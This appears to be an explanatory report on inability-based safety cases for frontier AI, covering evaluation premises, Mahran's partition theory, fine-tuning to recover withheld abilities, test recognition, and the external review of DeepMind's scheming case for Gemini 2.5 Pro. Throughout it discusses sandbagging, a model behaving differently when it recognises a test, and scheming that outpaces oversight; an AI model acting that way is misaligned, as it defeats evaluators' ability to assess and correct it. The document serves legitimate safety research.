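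To limit the work, the template suggests testing the least demanding attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that attacks have roughly the same order of difficulty for a model as for people. Nobody can write tasks in advance for entirely new kinds of attack, so the template relies on monitoring after release for those. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no agreed way to check that a list of dangerous capabilities is complete.

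The second premise is that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the ability. The effort required depends on the attacker. For a capable attacker, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to combine prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement. Even then, a state with a private database of software flaws might get more from fine-tuning than the evaluators did. A cautious threshold leaves some margin for this.

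A third premise is that the model performs as well as it can. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) states this assumption for dangerous-capability evaluations in general. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*, would violate it.

The developer must also assume that the inability lasts. In *Safety Cases* (2024), the standard inability argument includes the premise that systems stay incapable even as they learn or people modify them. For a model on the developer's own servers, Goemans and colleagues ask for a plan to revise the safety case when circumstances change and another to withdraw the model in an emergency. They note that harm could outpace the monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them.

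### What an evaluator can perceive

Mahran's partition theory, published in October 2026, is about the premise of cooperation. It describes every agent, whether a model or an evaluator, by the inputs it can tell apart.

Suppose four inputs are worked solutions to the same sum, one for each combination of final answer (7 or 8) and reasoning (sound or flawed). An evaluator who reads only the final answer sorts them into two groups, the 7s and the 8s. This grouping is her *partition*. She runs what Mahran calls an *echo test*, in which she sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to her.

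The table gives possible replies from three models. The first reads both the answer and the reasoning, the second reads only the answer, and the third reads only the reasoning.

| Input | Reads both | Reads the answer | Reads the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, sound | 7, sound | 7, sound | 7, sound |
| 7, flawed | 7, sound | 7, sound | 7, flawed |
| 8, sound | 8, sound | 8, sound | 7, sound |
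| 8, flawed | 8, sound | 8, sound | 7, flawed |
| Accepted by the evaluator | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The first two models give identical replies, so the evaluator cannot tell that one of them can read the reasoning. The third model must give the same reply to both sound solutions because it cannot tell them apart. That reply contains only one final answer, and the answer is wrong for one of them. The same happens with the two flawed solutions.

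Mahran proves both results in general. If the model distinguishes every pair of inputs that the evaluator distinguishes, each of its groups lies inside one of hers. The model's group for an input then determines hers, so the model can base its replies on her grouping alone and behave exactly like a model that distinguishes no more than she does. Mahran calls this *emulation from above*. In *detection from below*, the model puts two inputs in the same group although no reply is acceptable for both. It then fails on at least one of them, and an evaluator who tries both will see the failure.

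A model that passes the echo test on every input must distinguish at least what the evaluator does, so passing sets a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, but not an upper bound. An argument that the model is unable requires an upper bound, and a failure provides one only if the model would have passed had it been able to. Mahran concludes that a developer whose safety case is based on behaviour alone must assume that the model is cooperating.

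A sharper evaluator catches more failures, but the developer must still make this assumption. Suppose a second evaluator, who reads the reasoning, joins the first. If the first model keeps giving the replies in the table, it now fails on both flawed solutions. The second model, which cannot read the reasoning, also fails on both, so the two evaluators still cannot tell an unused ability from a missing one.

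Treating failure as a sign of concealment would be worse. With the original evaluator, this rule would flag the third model, which hides nothing, and clear the first even if it were concealing its ability to read the reasoning. Mahran therefore recommends also testing concealment detectors on models that are genuinely weak.

### How much depends on the axioms

The theory assumes that a model always gives the same reply to the same input and carries nothing over from one question to the next, so its theorems don't cover agents with memory. Without this axiom, the floor can disappear. If the evaluator sends the four solutions in the order of the table, a model can pass without reading them by counting the questions and answering 7 twice and then 8 twice. There is still no ceiling, because a model with memory can ignore that memory and reply as before. For a bare model, the evaluator can restore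 the axiom by starting a new conversation for each question, but she may be unable to do this for an agent whose memory she cannot reset.

Random sampling weakens the floor much less. Mahran treats the random seed as part of the input. If the evaluator cannot fix the seed, a model that confuses two inputs may pass on both by luck. Its replies to the two inputs come from the same distribution, so if it passes on the first with probability p, it passes on the second with probability at most 1 − p. The chance of passing on both is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds one in four. If the evaluator sends each input five times, the chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

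The gap between telling inputs apart and doing something useful with them is more serious. A program that copies its input passes every echo test, because it distinguishes every input. Most language models can repeat short prompts, so by Mahran's definition they already distinguish those prompts. A floor on discrimination is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model can design a weapon or break into a server. Mahran accepts that discrimination is necessary for competence but not sufficient.

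A model may also be unable to emulate a weaker one. The theorem shows that a suitable rule for choosing replies exists, but the model may be unable to compute it. To imitate a weaker model exactly, it would have to predict the weaker model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

A simpler point, close to Srivastava's two-model argument, still applies to safety cases and does not need partitions. If an able model gives exactly the same replies as an unable one, no behavioural test can tell them apart. An evaluator may well notice an imperfect imitation, but the developer still needs some reason to believe that the model is not imitating an unable one.

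### Recovering a withheld ability by training

Mahran's theorems apply to a model whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning produces a different model, so it can bring out an ability that no test of the original would reveal.

Mahran discusses several studies in which researchers built models that withheld an ability and then tried to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often worked. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) found that prompting alone was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning worked for one model. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights. In one of their settings, this raised the scores of underperforming models in all 17 pairings of model and benchmark, whereas noise predictably lowers the scores of models already performing at full ability.

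These researchers knew the ability was there and could tell when they had recovered it. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model of unknown ability and sees no improvement has to explain why the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it. Balesni and colleagues list conditions under which such training should work.

One assumption is that the fine-tuning examples show performance at least as good as the model's own. If evaluators collect them from a model that is already underperforming, they will train it to perform badly. The examples also have to suit the model. Suppose a model can solve hard physics problems by running simulations, but the examples all derive exact solutions. Fine-tuning could then steer it away from its better method and lower its score.

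Tasks with many steps are harder to cover with training examples, because after a few steps of its own the model may be in a situation unlike any of them. Balesni and colleagues regard it as an open question whether an advanced model could then return to underperforming. They also assume that the model cannot resist the training itself. In 2024 they thought that doing so might be far beyond the systems of the time.

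Evaluators can also look for indirect signs. Balesni and colleagues would investigate further if a larger model did no better on dangerous tasks than smaller models in the same series. This check requires comparable models, tested at regular intervals as general capability grows.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A developer cannot easily establish from a model's behaviour that it is cooperating. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains this difficulty for alignment, meaning whether a model follows the intended rules. The same difficulty affects the premise that a model is doing its best.

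Santos-Grueiro's main theorem has three assumptions. The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions. The model's behaviour may depend on clues that correlate with being under test. Finally, two hypotheses about the model predict the same behaviour in all the tested interactions but different behaviour elsewhere. The tests therefore cannot show which hypothesis is true, a situation Santos-Grueiro calls *normative indistinguishability*.

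The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption and does not require the model to adapt to being tested. Adaptation matters because it makes an obvious remedy, testing the model on users' prompts, unreliable. The results will carry over to users if the model's behaviour does not depend on being tested, but a model that adapts may reply differently to the same prompts whenever something else reveals that it is being tested.

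A simulation in the paper shows how large the difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid with patches of deadly lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge during testing, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava in either case, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009 per cent of tests and the second in 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent.

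Santos-Grueiro also limits how far behaviour can change. Let I be the amount of information, in nats, that everything the model sees carries about whether it is under test. If testing and deployment are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most

> √(2I)

Suppose the only clue would let an ideal guesser tell tests from real use 55 per cent of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the clue always distinguishes tests from real use, I is about 0.69 and the bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the difference.

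A developer could therefore support the premise of cooperation by making tests hard to recognise, though this may be getting more difficult. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour, which is reassuring about the behaviour it observed, but the bound offers little help when the clues are this clear.

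A model's dependence on a clue can also be fragile. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one label when its instructions mentioned a test and another when they mentioned deployment. The model was right every time with the original wording, but with reworded instructions it gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds of cases. Varying the signs of a test may therefore expose a simple dependence on them, though one artificial example is weak evidence about models that pick up such clues in ordinary training.

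### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and where it is running and can use that knowledge. They used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked what it would need. If both abilities are necessary, a model that lacks either one cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

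Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the case's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but disputed both halves of its argument.

The reviewers cited two accidents against the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion. Although accidents do not show how easily a model could cause such damage on purpose, these two show that one bad change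 can get through ordinary checks without anyone hiding it. A model might therefore need much less than top human stealth.

The reviewers counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them checked whether a model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They judged that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

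Their objection about cooperation is the hardest to answer. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might underperform on the tests but, according to the reviewers, gave no argument to rule it out. The natural argument, that the model is not aware or deceptive enough to do so, would be circular because the tests are meant to show that it lacks those abilities. Balesni and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a developer cannot assume a model is unable to sandbag while testing it for the abilities that sandbagging requires.

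Part of the case also depends on control rather than inability. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need exceptional stealth because people would oversee it at least as closely as they oversee employees. The reviewers replied that a model can act much faster than an employee and produce more work than anyone can check. The claim therefore applies only where the oversight works.

The reviewers also found the time limit too informal. The case was meant to hold for immediate successors within four months, but developers use that time to improve planning and awareness because these make products more useful. More fundamentally, the reviewers doubted that any black-box test could be enough. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm often aim for a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about three billion independent tests without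 a failure.

That standard would rule out behavioural evidence for any powerful model, and DeepMind may not have meant the case to meet it. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard and attribute its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. In its original paper, DeepMind had already listed several of the same weaknesses, including sandbagging and the differences between models and employees, but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers respond that a developer who accepts such risks should estimate them and explain why they are acceptable.

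Some of the same researchers considered a customer's position in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They imagined a robotics company that lets an AI agent write code for machines working near people. They found that this customer would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could build into its own safety case, but that developers do not currently provide one. A claim about DeepMind's internal use does not automatically carry over to a factory, for the same reason that equal test results do not make two components interchangeable in every program.

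### What developers have claimed

Developers' statements differ widely in how much they claim. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its report said that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", a set of stronger protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that its policy required the higher standard unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. Missing evidence therefore counted in favour of protection, and the statement was not a finding that the model was dangerous. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next standard, ASL-4, because its evaluations placed the model below the thresholds for it. That is a claim of inability, but only about the more advanced capabilities that ASL-4 is meant for. For the less advanced ones, the case for release rested on safeguards designed to withstand sophisticated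 non-state attackers.

OpenAI could not rely on such safeguards for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Its researchers instead fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They reported that it was still weaker than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. This claim covers more contexts than an ordinary test because K includes changes to the weights. It still depends on OpenAI's training data and methods being about as good as an attacker's, then and later. Because the comparison is with o3 rather than a model that never learned the material, it also does not show that gpt-oss gives an attacker no head start.

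Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was more explicit about time. According to DeepMind's reviewers, the company tests whether a model reaches an alert threshold for each dangerous capability. If the model does not, the company extends its claim of inability to untested models by assuming that any developed before the next round of regular tests will not reach the threshold either.

By 2026, Anthropic was relying less on yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 gives more weight to overall assessments of risk. In a later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Such a rating depends on what a model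 can do, how it tends to behave and what would stop it, so it isn't a claim that the model is unable to cause harm.

The company did make a narrower claim of inability for Mythos 5.1, concluding that the model could not replace the very specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a new chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that this conclusion depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of was from May 2026. Human studies may be more realistic, but a developer cannot quickly repeat them whenever a new tool or scaffold appears.

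| Model | What the developer claimed | Contexts covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | below the ASL-4 thresholds, but possibly not below the ASL-3 ones | for ASL-4, the evaluations that Anthropic ran; for ASL-3, no claim of inability, only safeguards against attackers other than states |
| gpt-oss (2025) | weaker than o3 in biology and hacking, even after hostile fine-tuning | the fine-tuning and tools that OpenAI tried |
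| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | unable to cause severe harm by scheming | internal use under human oversight, for about four months |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | unable to replace rare weapons expertise | use by a well-resourced team, as studied in human-run and automated evaluations |

The claim for Mythos 5.1 also concerns only whether it can replace a leading expert. A model that can't do that could still give substantial help to someone who knows much less.
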